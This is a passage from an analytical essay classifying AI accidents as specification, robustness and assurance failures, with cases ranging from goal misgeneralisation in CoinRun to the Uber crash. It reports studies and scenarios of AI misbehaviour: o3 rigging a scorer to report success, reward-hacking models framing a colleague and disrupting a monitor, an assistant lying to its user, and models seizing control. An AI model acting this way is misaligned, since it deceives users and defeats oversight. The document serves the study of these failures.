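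Ortega and Maini's scheme describes a system at three levels, which *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains with a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to arrive in reasonable time with nothing broken. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does in use. An accident can start where the design specification differs from the ideal one, or where the revealed specification differs from the design.

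| Where the problem lies | Class in the 2018 scheme | What might happen with the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Between ideal and design | Specification (a design problem) | The formula omits spilling, so the robot tips the mug and pours out the tea |
| Between design and revealed, because the system exploits a flaw in how its objective works | Specification (an emergent problem) | The robot alters the sensor that reports where the mug is |
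| Between design and revealed, because something disturbs the system | Robustness | The mug is wetter than any in training, and the gripper drops it |
| In people's ability to notice and correct either gap | Assurance | The arm swings towards a person, and nobody can stop it |

Papers differ on which gap they call "misspecification". *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines it as the gap between the ideal and design specifications, where the designer meant one thing and implemented another. *The governance misspecification problem*, which applies the idea to legal rules, defines it as the gap between the ideal and revealed specifications, so any system that fails to do what its creators intended is misspecified. Under the second definition, the agent that walks into the lava has a specification problem, and robustness failures are a type of specification failure. The first definition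 keeps the classes separate and matches the rule that Leike and colleagues used.

The definition of a specification failure depends on how much "specification" covers. *Alignment of Language Agents* includes the training environment and the learning algorithm as well as the reward. By that standard the lava task was also misspecified, because someone chose to keep the bridge in one place throughout training. Under a definition this broad, nearly every design mistake is a specification failure, and engineers can no longer use the label to decide whether to rewrite the objective or collect more varied data.

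A broken vase has been used as an example of both specification and robustness problems. Amodei and colleagues (2016) used it to illustrate side effects, a specification problem. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) uses it to illustrate robustness: a robotic vacuum cleaner breaks a vase because its training data contained none and it has not learned that they are fragile. Both classifications can be right, depending on the robot's reward. Practice with vases will probably help if the reward counts breakages, but no amount will help if it ignores them.

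The same question separates two kinds of bias that need different repairs. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants, which learned from the résumés of past hires. It marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain" because its objective was to find people like past employees, while the company wanted strong candidates. More résumés of the same sort would not have helped. CSET, a research centre discussed below, describes a hypothetical skin cancer app that misses cancers on dark skin because its training data come mainly from northern Europe. The app's objective is fine, and broader data would improve it.

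Assurance concerns whether people can find the gaps belonging to the other classes and do something about them. It has no gap of its own in this scheme. *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, adopted the scheme and defined assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling a system before and during its operation. The workshop put interruptibility under assurance, although Leike and colleagues had classed the off-switch problem as one of specification. Specification fits because a faulty reward leads the agent to disable the switch, and assurance fits because people then lose control of the agent.

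### One power program, two blackouts

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adapted the three classes for governments. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) credit DeepMind's framework and keep its meanings of specification and robustness. They define assurance failures a little more narrowly than the workshop did, as cases where people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it operates.

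The scenarios are fictional, but most are based on real incidents. Two concern OptiVolt, a program that schedules a utility's power stations. It predicts profits minute by minute from a wide range of data, starts stations when predicted profits are high, and shuts them down when predicted profits fall below zero.

The first scenario is a robustness failure. While debugging software, an engineer at the regional grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge oversupply of electricity into a public feed. The error lasts a few seconds, but by then OptiVolt has shut down several large plants, causing a blackout across the region.

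A year later the utility runs a new version that discards obviously false data. During an unprecedented heat wave, electricity prices soar and the program continually adjusts the plants' output to profit from small differences in price. Its objective omits wear on the turbines. In the fifth week dozens of them fail, causing another wave of blackouts. This time every input was accurate and the program pursued its objective very well, so this is a specification failure.

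The classes earn their keep here by separating repairs that work from repairs that don't.

| Change | First blackout | Second blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Discard obviously false data | Prevents it | No effect, because the data were true |
| Include turbine wear in the objective | No effect, because the data still show an oversupply | Makes it much less likely |
| Require an operator's consent to shut down several plants at once | Probably prevents it | Little effect, because no single command looks dangerous |
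| Measure stress on the turbines and slow the program when it rises | No effect | Probably prevents it |

The second story also shows that an accident in unusual conditions is not necessarily a robustness failure. The heat wave was unprecedented, but it only exposed an omission that had probably been in the objective from the start. Even with perfect forecasts of the heat, the program would have worn out the turbines.

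Some of the cases stretch the ordinary meaning of "accident". In one of the robustness scenarios, insurgents steal the code of a military targeting program, work out which painted patterns it will classify as enemy vehicles, and paint them on the roofs of school buses. The air force then bombs several of the buses. The insurgents intended this harm, but the system's designers and users did not, so for them it is still an accident. The class of robustness failures can therefore include attacks.

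### What makes accidents more likely

Arnold and Toner also list five conditions that they expect to make severe accidents more likely. They base the list on earlier accidents with AI and other technologies, not on a statistical comparison.

Competitive pressure leads companies and armed forces to deploy faulty systems or cut short their testing. Complexity lets an error spread through parts that depend on each other in ways nobody fully understands. Some systems act too quickly for anyone to intervene, as OptiVolt did in a few seconds. Untrained or distracted users trust a system too much. Finally, copies of a model share its flaws, so a mistake in the vision software used by a fleet of self-driving cars could make any of them crash.

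None of these factors creates a wrong objective or a strange input by itself. Speed, complexity and poor training mainly make people less likely to catch a fault in time, so they bear most directly on assurance. Competition makes every kind of fault more likely to reach the public, and the number of copies determines how much harm a fault of any class does once it gets there. Because these factors can contribute to accidents in all three classes, an accident report would need to record both the class and the factors involved.

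### Hazards and layers of defence

A few months after the CSET brief, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a different division of research, into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that this division covers more than the 2016 paper, which dealt more directly with alignment and robustness.

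Robustness here means withstanding both rare events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring covers detecting anomalies, getting models to state honestly how certain they are, and finding hidden abilities or "backdoors", harmful behaviours that an attacker has planted to be set off by a particular trigger. Alignment includes most of what the other schemes call specification, as well as the difficulty of pursuing even a well-specified goal. Systemic safety concerns a system's surroundings, including the security of its computers and how well the institutions that run it make decisions.

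Some of this lies outside the study of accidents. Monitoring, for example, is partly meant to catch people who misuse a model. The four areas also overlap, since one problem may need work in several. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss reward hacking under alignment, but they say that reducing it depends mainly on robustness and monitoring. When a neural network supplies the reward, an agent that searches for the network's errors acts much like an attacker, so the network has to be robust against the agent.

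The paper's appendix explains what the areas have in common. A hazard is something that could cause harm, and its risk is a product:

risk = how common the hazard is × how much exposure there is to it × how much damage it does

One example of a hazard is a wet floor. Systemic safety is like a fan that dries the floor sooner, and monitoring is like warning signs that keep people off it. Robustness is like the resilience of young adults, who are hurt less than the elderly if they fall. Alignment makes the machine itself less hazardous, something like a floor that does not get slippery.

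Suppose a building has 20 wet patches a year, 50 people walk over each, and one walker in a hundred falls. That makes 20 × 50 × 0.01 = 10 falls a year. If signs turn away nine people in ten, there is 1 fall a year. If the floor never gets wet, there are no falls, with or without signs.

The four areas are thus ways to reduce harm, and Hendrycks and colleagues draw them as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice may cover. This arrangement suits a research programme but is awkward as a classification of accidents, because an accident happens only when several slices have failed, and the scheme does not single out any one of them as the cause.

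### How "oversight" changed its meaning

In 2016, oversight meant giving a system feedback during training, which took too many resources to do often. By 2021, CSET's third class covered whether anyone is watching a finished system in operation, understands it and can stop it.

Training feedback and operator control can fail separately. OptiVolt learned from years of archived market data and needed nobody to grade its decisions during training, so a shortage of human feedback played no part in its troubles. Its operators still could not react within a few seconds, and better feedback would not have changed that. A program that summarises long legal documents might have the opposite problem. Its trainers can't feasibly check each summary against the original, so they reward summaries that merely sound right. Anyone who uses the program can already switch it off whenever they like, so faster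 controls would not improve the summaries.

The two senses are easy to confuse. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes the 2016 problem as the cost of frequently evaluating the objective and mentions, in brackets, monitoring how well the system does at certain tasks, which a reader could take to mean supervision after release.

The meaning of "assurance" has also shifted. The overview that opens CSET's own series on key concepts says that assurance seeks to establish that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system. It leaves out control, which Arnold and Toner include. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) accordingly treats CSET's assurance as much the same as interpretability, the study of why a model behaves as it does, and finds the three classes important but insufficient for aircraft. In *Exploring Clusters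 of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) chose to count publications on robustness, interpretability and reward learning.

Narrowing the definition to cover only understanding would exclude at least one of Arnold and Toner's own scenarios. In it, faulty wiring gives an airliner's autopilot a false heading, and the plane banks hard during the approach to Dallas. The pilots pull back on the wheel, but a stabilising feature softens sudden inputs, and the plane crashes. The pilots could see that something was badly wrong, but they lacked control.

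*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "assurance" for something closer to certification. Part of its research programme is to specify and validate the desired behaviour, then design a system that meets the specification, then verify that it does. Its "high-confidence assurances" belong to the last step, which finds gaps between the design and the revealed behaviour. The second version of OptiVolt would pass this kind of verification because it did what its specification required. Only the first step, in which people check the specification itself, could have caught the missing turbines.

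### Is assurance a cause or a missing defence?

Arnold and Toner list assurance failures as a third type, alongside specification and robustness failures. Yet all of their assurance scenarios begin with some other fault. A tanker's vision system gives no alarm as the ship approaches half-sunken debris on a foggy night. A program called Routr, which has distributed New York's ambulances well for weeks, starts sending them to a few hospitals in Queens on New Year's Day. The autopilot receives a false heading, which is a robustness failure by Arnold and Toner's own definition. None of these accidents would have happened without the first fault, because failing to monitor a system that works perfectly harms nobody. On this view, assurance is a defence, and calling its absence a third type of accident counts the same events twice.

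There is also a good case for treating it as a cause. Modern systems have too many possible inputs to test them all, and testing a sample shows how a system does on average but reveals little about extreme cases. Some faults will therefore always remain, and whether they hurt anyone depends on the people around the system. The tanker's captains had begun to skip the human lookout because the vision system was so good. An investigator might fairly conclude that the difference that night was that nobody was on watch. In the ambulance case, the dispatchers noticed the strange pattern but didn't intervene, because the program's odd decisions had always turned out well before.

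The autopilot is stronger evidence for a separate class, because its stabilising feature worked against the pilots rather than merely failing to help them. Arnold and Toner add that a system might resist control because it learned in training that resisting increases its reward, as A2C did when it pressed the button. A2C is less convincing evidence for a separate class, since its reward completely explains its behaviour.

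Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate the two meanings of oversight. Feedback during training shapes what the system learns to do, so poor feedback causes bad behaviour in the same sense that a badly written reward does. Monitoring during operation usually comes after the behaviour has formed, and can only stop it or let it through. It is therefore a defence rather than a cause, unless the control mechanism itself does something harmful, as in the airliner case.

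Monitoring is not a fully independent defence. *The Missing Layer* (2026) treats oversight of a deployed system as a stack of layers, including one for the specification and one for monitors, and argues that a failure in the specification spreads to all the others. Someone has to decide what a monitor looks for, and the people who left something out of the specification can leave it out of the monitor too. If the utility had monitored only OptiVolt's profits and output during the heat wave, the readings would have looked excellent until the turbines broke.

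It therefore makes sense to record the initial fault and the missing defence in separate columns when counting accidents. For the ambulance case, the initial fault would be "unknown" and the missing defence would be "dispatchers did not intervene". The tanker's entry would look similar, because months of technical work might not reveal why the vision system gave no alarm. Investigators can often establish that nobody intervened long before they can explain what the model did. If they file such cases under assurance alone, that class will contain many accidents whose initial fault is unknown.

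## Where does a system that learned the wrong goal belong?

An agent trained on a reward that measures exactly what its designers want may still learn to pursue something else that earns the same score. If conditions change so that pursuing this other goal no longer achieves what the designers want, the agent still pursues it competently. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It fits poorly into the three classes of accident because the objective is right, as in a robustness failure, but the system competently does the wrong thing, as in a specification failure.

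### Inner and outer misalignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied much of the vocabulary. It describes training as a search for a network that scores well on the training objective, or "base objective". The resulting network may itself search, for example by comparing plans and choosing the one that ranks highest on some internal measure. Such a network is called a "mesa-optimiser" ("mesa" being a proposed opposite of "meta"), and its internal measure is the "mesa-objective". Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever measure happened to produce good scores in training.

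Outer misalignment is a gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective, while inner misalignment is a gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. In the cleaning robot's sum of losses, outer misalignment covers both the objective gap and the evaluation gap, since both concern the signal the robot trains on. Inner misalignment is one possible source of the learning gap.

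Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Two objectives then give the same score:

base objective = 1 if the agent reaches a door, otherwise 0

alternative = 1 if the agent reaches something red, otherwise 0

No amount of training in these mazes can favour one goal over the other. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may go to a door or to a red object, and either would take the same skill at navigating. Hubinger and colleagues call a system pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not on all the data it might meet later. They worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system works out what its training rewards and pursues that only as a means to some other end.

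### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed the effect from the red doors thought experiment in trained agents. The agents played CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

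The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, as if they had learned to move to the right.

It is harder to measure how completely the agents ignored the coin, because an agent running through a level will sometimes hit it by accident. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a baseline agent that ignores the coin got it 55.5% of the time. An agent with the standard training got it only 3.63 percentage points more often, and even that advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline, also found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than chance would predict. The agents therefore learned at most a weak tendency to seek the coin.

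When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and more randomness reduced the misses further.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in other kinds of system. The table combines some of its cases with others from Langosco and colleagues.

| Intended goal | What changed after training | What the system did |
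|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese in a maze | The cheese, until then always at the top right, could be anywhere | It went to the top right corner |
| Open chests, each of which uses up a key | Keys became twice as common as chests, where chests had been twice as common | It collected all the keys before opening the last chest |
| Collect apples and avoid monsters | Episodes lasted 200 steps instead of 25 | It went on collecting shields after the monsters were gone |
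| Visit coloured spheres in the right order | A guide that knew the order gave way to one that got it wrong | It followed the guide and lost points |
| Work out a sum, asking only for unknown values | Sums had no unknowns, where every example had had two | It asked "What's 6?" |

The last case involved Gopher, a language model given only ten worked examples in its prompt and no reinforcement learning for the task. In the monster game, the agent changed its own conditions. Monsters were almost always around in the first 25 steps, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In longer games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and entered a situation it had never trained for. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

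Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new settings, and some other goal must correlate with the intended one during training but not afterwards. Both conditions are common in real tasks. The agent is more likely to learn the other goal if that goal is simpler to recognise, or if the agent has more frequent chances to achieve it, as it did with keys compared with chests.

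### Robustness or specification?

Under the gridworld test, the CoinRun agent's failure is one of robustness, because the reward matches the designers' wishes exactly and the agent still does badly when its surroundings change. Hubinger and colleagues likewise call pseudo-alignment a "robustness problem", and Shah, Varma and colleagues treat goal misgeneralisation as a strict subset of robustness failures. When they turned their sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a robustness failure but not goal misgeneralisation.

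Langosco and colleagues add a test that uses only the score. Both kinds of agent do something unwanted, but one that exploits a bad reward scores highly, while one with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly, even by the reward it trained on. The boat that went back and forth over one arrow kept earning points, whereas the CoinRun agent earned nothing by running past the coin.

The argument for calling it a specification failure is that the designers put every coin on the right. Shah, Varma and colleagues say that the feedback in such cases is correct but "underspecified", because several goals fit it equally well. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things, and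 the agent's training did not distinguish between the two.

I would still classify these cases under robustness, because that category points to the fix. Rewriting CoinRun's reward would not help, since the agent is already rewarded only for getting the coin, but changing 2% of the levels does help.

This repair is limited because designers have to guess which of the very many constant features of training will matter later. Examples from Shah, Varma and colleagues include the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in rich countries. Shah and colleagues face the same difficulty in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper when they consider arguing that a system is safe because its training rewarded the right behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation undermines that argument, because it is unclear how anyone could show that training covered enough of the situations the system will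 meet.

Sometimes a failure cannot be classified from the system's behaviour alone. Shah, Varma and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery shop. If the raters had seen few harmful questions, the model may have learned the goal "give an informative answer" from good feedback, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred answers like this one, which would make it a specification failure. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent, and Shah, Varma and colleagues left the case open.

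### Does it need a class of its own?

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation is a natural category with its own causes and problems. The best reason to agree is the harm it can do. An agent that keeps its skills in new conditions can use them to reach very bad outcomes, whereas one that loses them usually achieves little. In the sphere task, an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The trained agent followed the bad guide to a large negative score, even though it could see each penalty as it arrived.

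Ordinary robustness failures also tend to shrink as a system becomes more skilful, but an agent with the wrong goal gets better at pursuing it. An engineer who checks only whether the system still functions in new conditions would count the CoinRun agent as a success.

But this is a reason to make goal misgeneralisation a subclass, not a fourth class. Langosco and colleagues compare it with failures under deliberate attack, which also have distinct causes and need distinct defences, yet most schemes classify those failures under robustness.

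A more basic objection is that a trained system may have no definite goal. One can describe almost anything as pursuing a goal. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but isn't trying to, because its designer did the optimising. Their definition of inner misalignment therefore requires a network that itself searches for good outcomes by some internal measure. Nobody has shown that the CoinRun agent does this, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses it. Their experiment shows goal misgeneralisation without showing inner misalignment in the 2019 sense, although later writers often treat the two as the same.

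Langosco and colleagues tried to make "having a goal" measurable by comparing two explanations of an agent's recorded path, τ. The first is that the agent was pursuing some reward R, and the second is that it was a "device" following a fixed rule d for reacting to what is in front of it.

p_agent(τ) = sum over all R of p(τ given R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over all d of p(τ given d) × η(d)

Here η is how plausible each reward or rule was before anyone saw the path. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and the first number is, on average, larger than the second. On a 20-by-20 grid, this measure gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.07 for paths that wandered at random unless they happened to cross a memorised route. The researchers scripted these paths themselves,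 so the test checks the formula and not a trained network. They concede that the sums soon become impossible to compute in large environments and that choosing sensible values of η is hard.

Their closer look at CoinRun strengthens the objection. The training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent passed through it. A system pursuing the critic's goal would have stopped there, but the actor kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. So one network had learned two wrong goals.

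Shah, Varma and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by asking for less. Under their definition, goal misgeneralisation has occurred if three things are true in the new setting:

- the system could do the intended task, in the sense that a little further tuning would make it do so well;
- its actual behaviour does not accomplish the intended task;
- its behaviour does accomplish some other task.

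The definition doesn't require a stored goal or desire, and it allows several goals to fit the same behaviour. This is enough for sorting accidents, because an investigator can see that the CoinRun agent could have collected the coin and didn't without deciding between "move right" and "reach the wall". To predict what the agent will do next, however, the investigator would need to distinguish between the two goals.

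### Separating the cause from the path to harm

In 2022, safety researchers at DeepMind sorted published accounts of how misaligned AI might cause an existential catastrophe, which would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They recorded the technical cause, which could be specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation or both, separately from the path to harm. Along one path, a system seeks power because power helps with almost any goal. Along the other, many systems that people depend on interact in ways nobody can easily stop.

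They classify the cause using only the feedback on the training data. Feedback is good if it rewards exactly those outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. If any of the feedback is bad, the failure counts as specification gaming. They admit that one bad rating among millions would decide the class even if it made no difference to the system. Large sets of human ratings nearly always contain some mistakes, so if the rule were applied literally, few real failures would count as goal misgeneralisation.

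Five of the accounts involve both causes and the power-seeking path. *Threat Model Literature Review*, the companion survey, summarises them and shows why the exact cause may matter little to the outcome. In Cotra's account, a single company trains a model called Alex on human feedback across many tasks. Alex may end up trying to maximise its reward or pursuing some other goal it picked up in training, and seizing control would serve either goal. In Ngo's account, rewards that imperfectly match human preferences teach a model a mixture of good and bad goals. A specification failure therefore produces the bad goals, which later generalise to situations that people cannot supervise.

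Researchers who use the scheme don't always agree on where an account belongs. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, which calls the inner and outer framework "still debated", puts a scenario by Cohen under goal misgeneralisation, whereas DeepMind puts it under specification gaming. Recording the path separately at least keeps such a dispute from affecting judgments about what harm the system would do.

### How a loophole in training can spread

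Experiments suggest that one class of failure can cause another. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that language models that had learned reward hacking on coding tasks then behaved badly in unrelated tests. The models had first learned about the hacks from their instructions or from invented documents, then gone through reinforcement learning on tasks with those loopholes.

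Outsiders could not repeat this exactly because they lacked Claude's internal values and the details of Anthropic's training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with openly available models. They wrote roughly 70,000 fake articles, papers and blog posts describing three hacks, and trained four models on these documents. After some ordinary instruction training, the models practised on programming problems whose tests had the three loopholes but whose instructions did not mention the hacks. Each model went through the procedure twice.

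Both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, while the two GPT-OSS models did not. The researchers then gave the Olmo models six tests of misaligned behaviour. The table shows the percentage of the time they misbehaved, overall and in two of the tests.

| Run | Overall | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
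| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

The framing test accounts for much of this. The overall figures match a plain average of the six tests, so the 65% in the first row contributes almost 11 of that model's 12.8 points. Without the framing test, its average would be 2.4%.

The comparison with models that had the same training but no working loopholes was also mixed. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than its comparison model. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B, because its comparison model had also begun to misbehave more. Two of the four models became more misaligned from training on the documents, before they had practised any hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found this in their own experiments. Some of the effect may therefore come from training on text about hacks. In another version of the experiment, which added instructions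 describing the hacks, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to hack and became significantly less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues conclude that their training produced reward hacking consistently but wider misalignment inconsistently.

Even an inconsistent effect is hard to classify. Hacking the tests is a specification failure, since the tests reward it. Framing a colleague earned the model nothing in training, so the faulty reward does not directly explain it. It also isn't goal misgeneralisation as Shah, Varma and colleagues define it, because that requires correct feedback, and these models got credit for cheating. An investigator would have to record that a specification failure in training led to a misaligned act in a different setting.

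If the second failure comes from the first, closing the loophole should prevent both. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a remedy aimed at the link between them. The study trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and patch weaknesses. A model trained to treat hacking as acceptable was expected to be less likely to become generally worse by doing it, but hacking still led to wider misalignment.

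### Two headings for one accident

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper divides what used to be called accidents into two areas, alongside misuse and structural risks. An accident counts as misalignment if the system knew that it was acting against the developer's intent, and as a mistake if it didn't. Accidents from the same older class can therefore fall into different areas.

| Case | Older class | Likely area in the 2025 scheme |
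|---|---|---|
| A cleaning robot washes a pet with soap | Robustness | Mistake |
| o3 replaces a scoring program with one that always reports success | Specification | Misalignment, since o3 could tell that such hacks went against the user's intention |
| The CoinRun agent passes the coin | Robustness (goal misgeneralisation) | Mistake, since the coin made no difference to the critic |
| A scheduling assistant lies to its user | Robustness (goal misgeneralisation) | Misalignment |

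The last case is a hypothetical one from Shah, Varma and colleagues. Before the pandemic, an assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life, which mostly means booking restaurants. When COVID arrives, the assistant knows that she would rather have a video call, but it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease so she will agree to dinner. This failure has the same technical cause as the CoinRun agent's. The two fall into different areas because only the assistant knows what the person wants.

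Sorting by what the system knows helps researchers detect deception. Shah, Varma and colleagues expected the worst cases to be those where a system actively deceives people, and such a system must somewhere represent the fact that its behaviour is unwanted. Researchers can look for that representation inside the network or train other models to reveal it, but a system that is simply mistaken has no such representation to find.

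The remedies that Shah and colleagues propose for misalignment correspond to the older classes. They first propose a better signal of what is good and bad, which addresses specification and scarce feedback. They then propose training on a wider range of inputs, which addresses goal misgeneralisation. Finally, they propose monitoring and limits on access in case the training has failed, and these measures correspond to assurance.

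The paper concerns severe harm, meaning harm large enough to damage humanity significantly. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of its scope because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause such harm than misuse or misalignment are. They don't count harms that happen regularly as severe, so a self-driving car crash doesn't qualify. Their classification therefore excludes, as too small, many of the accidents that the earlier ones set out to explain.

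The word "accident" has therefore become ambiguous. Amodei and colleagues used it for any unintended harm from poor design, whatever the system knew. Langosco and colleagues had already used it more narrowly, writing that failures of capability, unlike an agent capably pursuing the wrong goal, risk only "accidents due to incompetence". In that narrower sense an accident is close to what the 2025 paper calls a mistake, and neither o3's hacking nor the assistant's lie would count. Anyone counting accidents this way would also have to establish what the system knew, and would have to reclassify a case if researchers later examined the network and found that it had known all along.

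## How well do the categories explain accidents in deployed systems?

Most of the evidence for the classes comes from toy worlds, benchmarks and invented scenarios. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016 (unsafe exploration, side effects and scarce oversight) in real products, and found cases of each. But a technical malfunction was rarely the whole reported cause. More often the problem was how engineers, managers, users and machines interacted, which the 2016 list has no category for.

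### The Uber crash, second by second

The best-documented of these cases is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if needed.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that engineers had switched off a brake that would have saved her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, later described a longer chain of events. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes this record from the car, in which most of the classifications come from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

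| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed she was stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her |
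| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second wait before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Ended the wait, began to slow gently and sounded an alarm |
| 0.02 | Handed over control when the operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been and so treated her as a new, stationary object. When it kept one classification long enough to predict a path, it treated her as a vehicle or bicycle that would travel along the traffic lane, although she was walking across it.

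Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so the brakes took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. From 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, the car would cover about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before it stopped. To stop in time, the software had to begin braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. By then it had been tracking the pedestrian for 3.5 seconds, but it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

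Uber's engineers had added the one-second wait because they feared false alarms. During the wait, the software was supposed to check the hazard, or the operator to take over, but no alarm sounded when the wait began. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would slow the car gently, although hard braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber's design also turned off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brake during tests.

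The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. It attributed these failures to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Raji and Dobbe write that the NTSB declared the safety culture to be the official cause. That overstates the finding, though the company's failures take up much of the report.

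### Which class does the crash belong to?

Raji and Dobbe use the crash to illustrate unsafe exploration, since Uber put the public at risk to collect data for a system it expected to fail. This stretches the term's 2016 meaning, because the car was not trying out new actions when it hit her.

I would put the failure to predict the pedestrian's path under robustness, because the software could not cope with someone walking a bicycle across the middle of a road. The braking rule looks more like a specification failure, since it gave no value to reducing the speed of a collision. The distracted operator belongs under oversight. Each class explains part of the crash, but several faults had little to do with machine learning. For example, discarding an object's history whenever its label changes is an ordinary programming decision. Raji and Dobbe argue that safety researchers neglect such mistakes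 in building, integrating and maintaining a system.

The classes also don't explain why safety depended so much on one operator. According to Fortune (2019), less than five months before the crash Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, when competitors such as Cruise still used two. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Its managers could review video of the operators, but the NTSB found that they rarely did.

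Correcting either the software or the operator's inattention might have saved the pedestrian's life, so it isn't obvious that these facts are the "real" cause and the software a superficial one. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If the company's claim is right, a technical repair alone would have been enough. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the harm.

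Better tracking fixes one flaw, but a watchful operator can also prevent other accidents by catching flaws that nobody has found yet. For experimental software, which its makers expect to fail in unknown ways, a watchful operator matters more than better tracking. This is a good reason to record the missing defence separately from the initial fault, as the ambulance and tanker cases suggested.

### Two older theories of accidents

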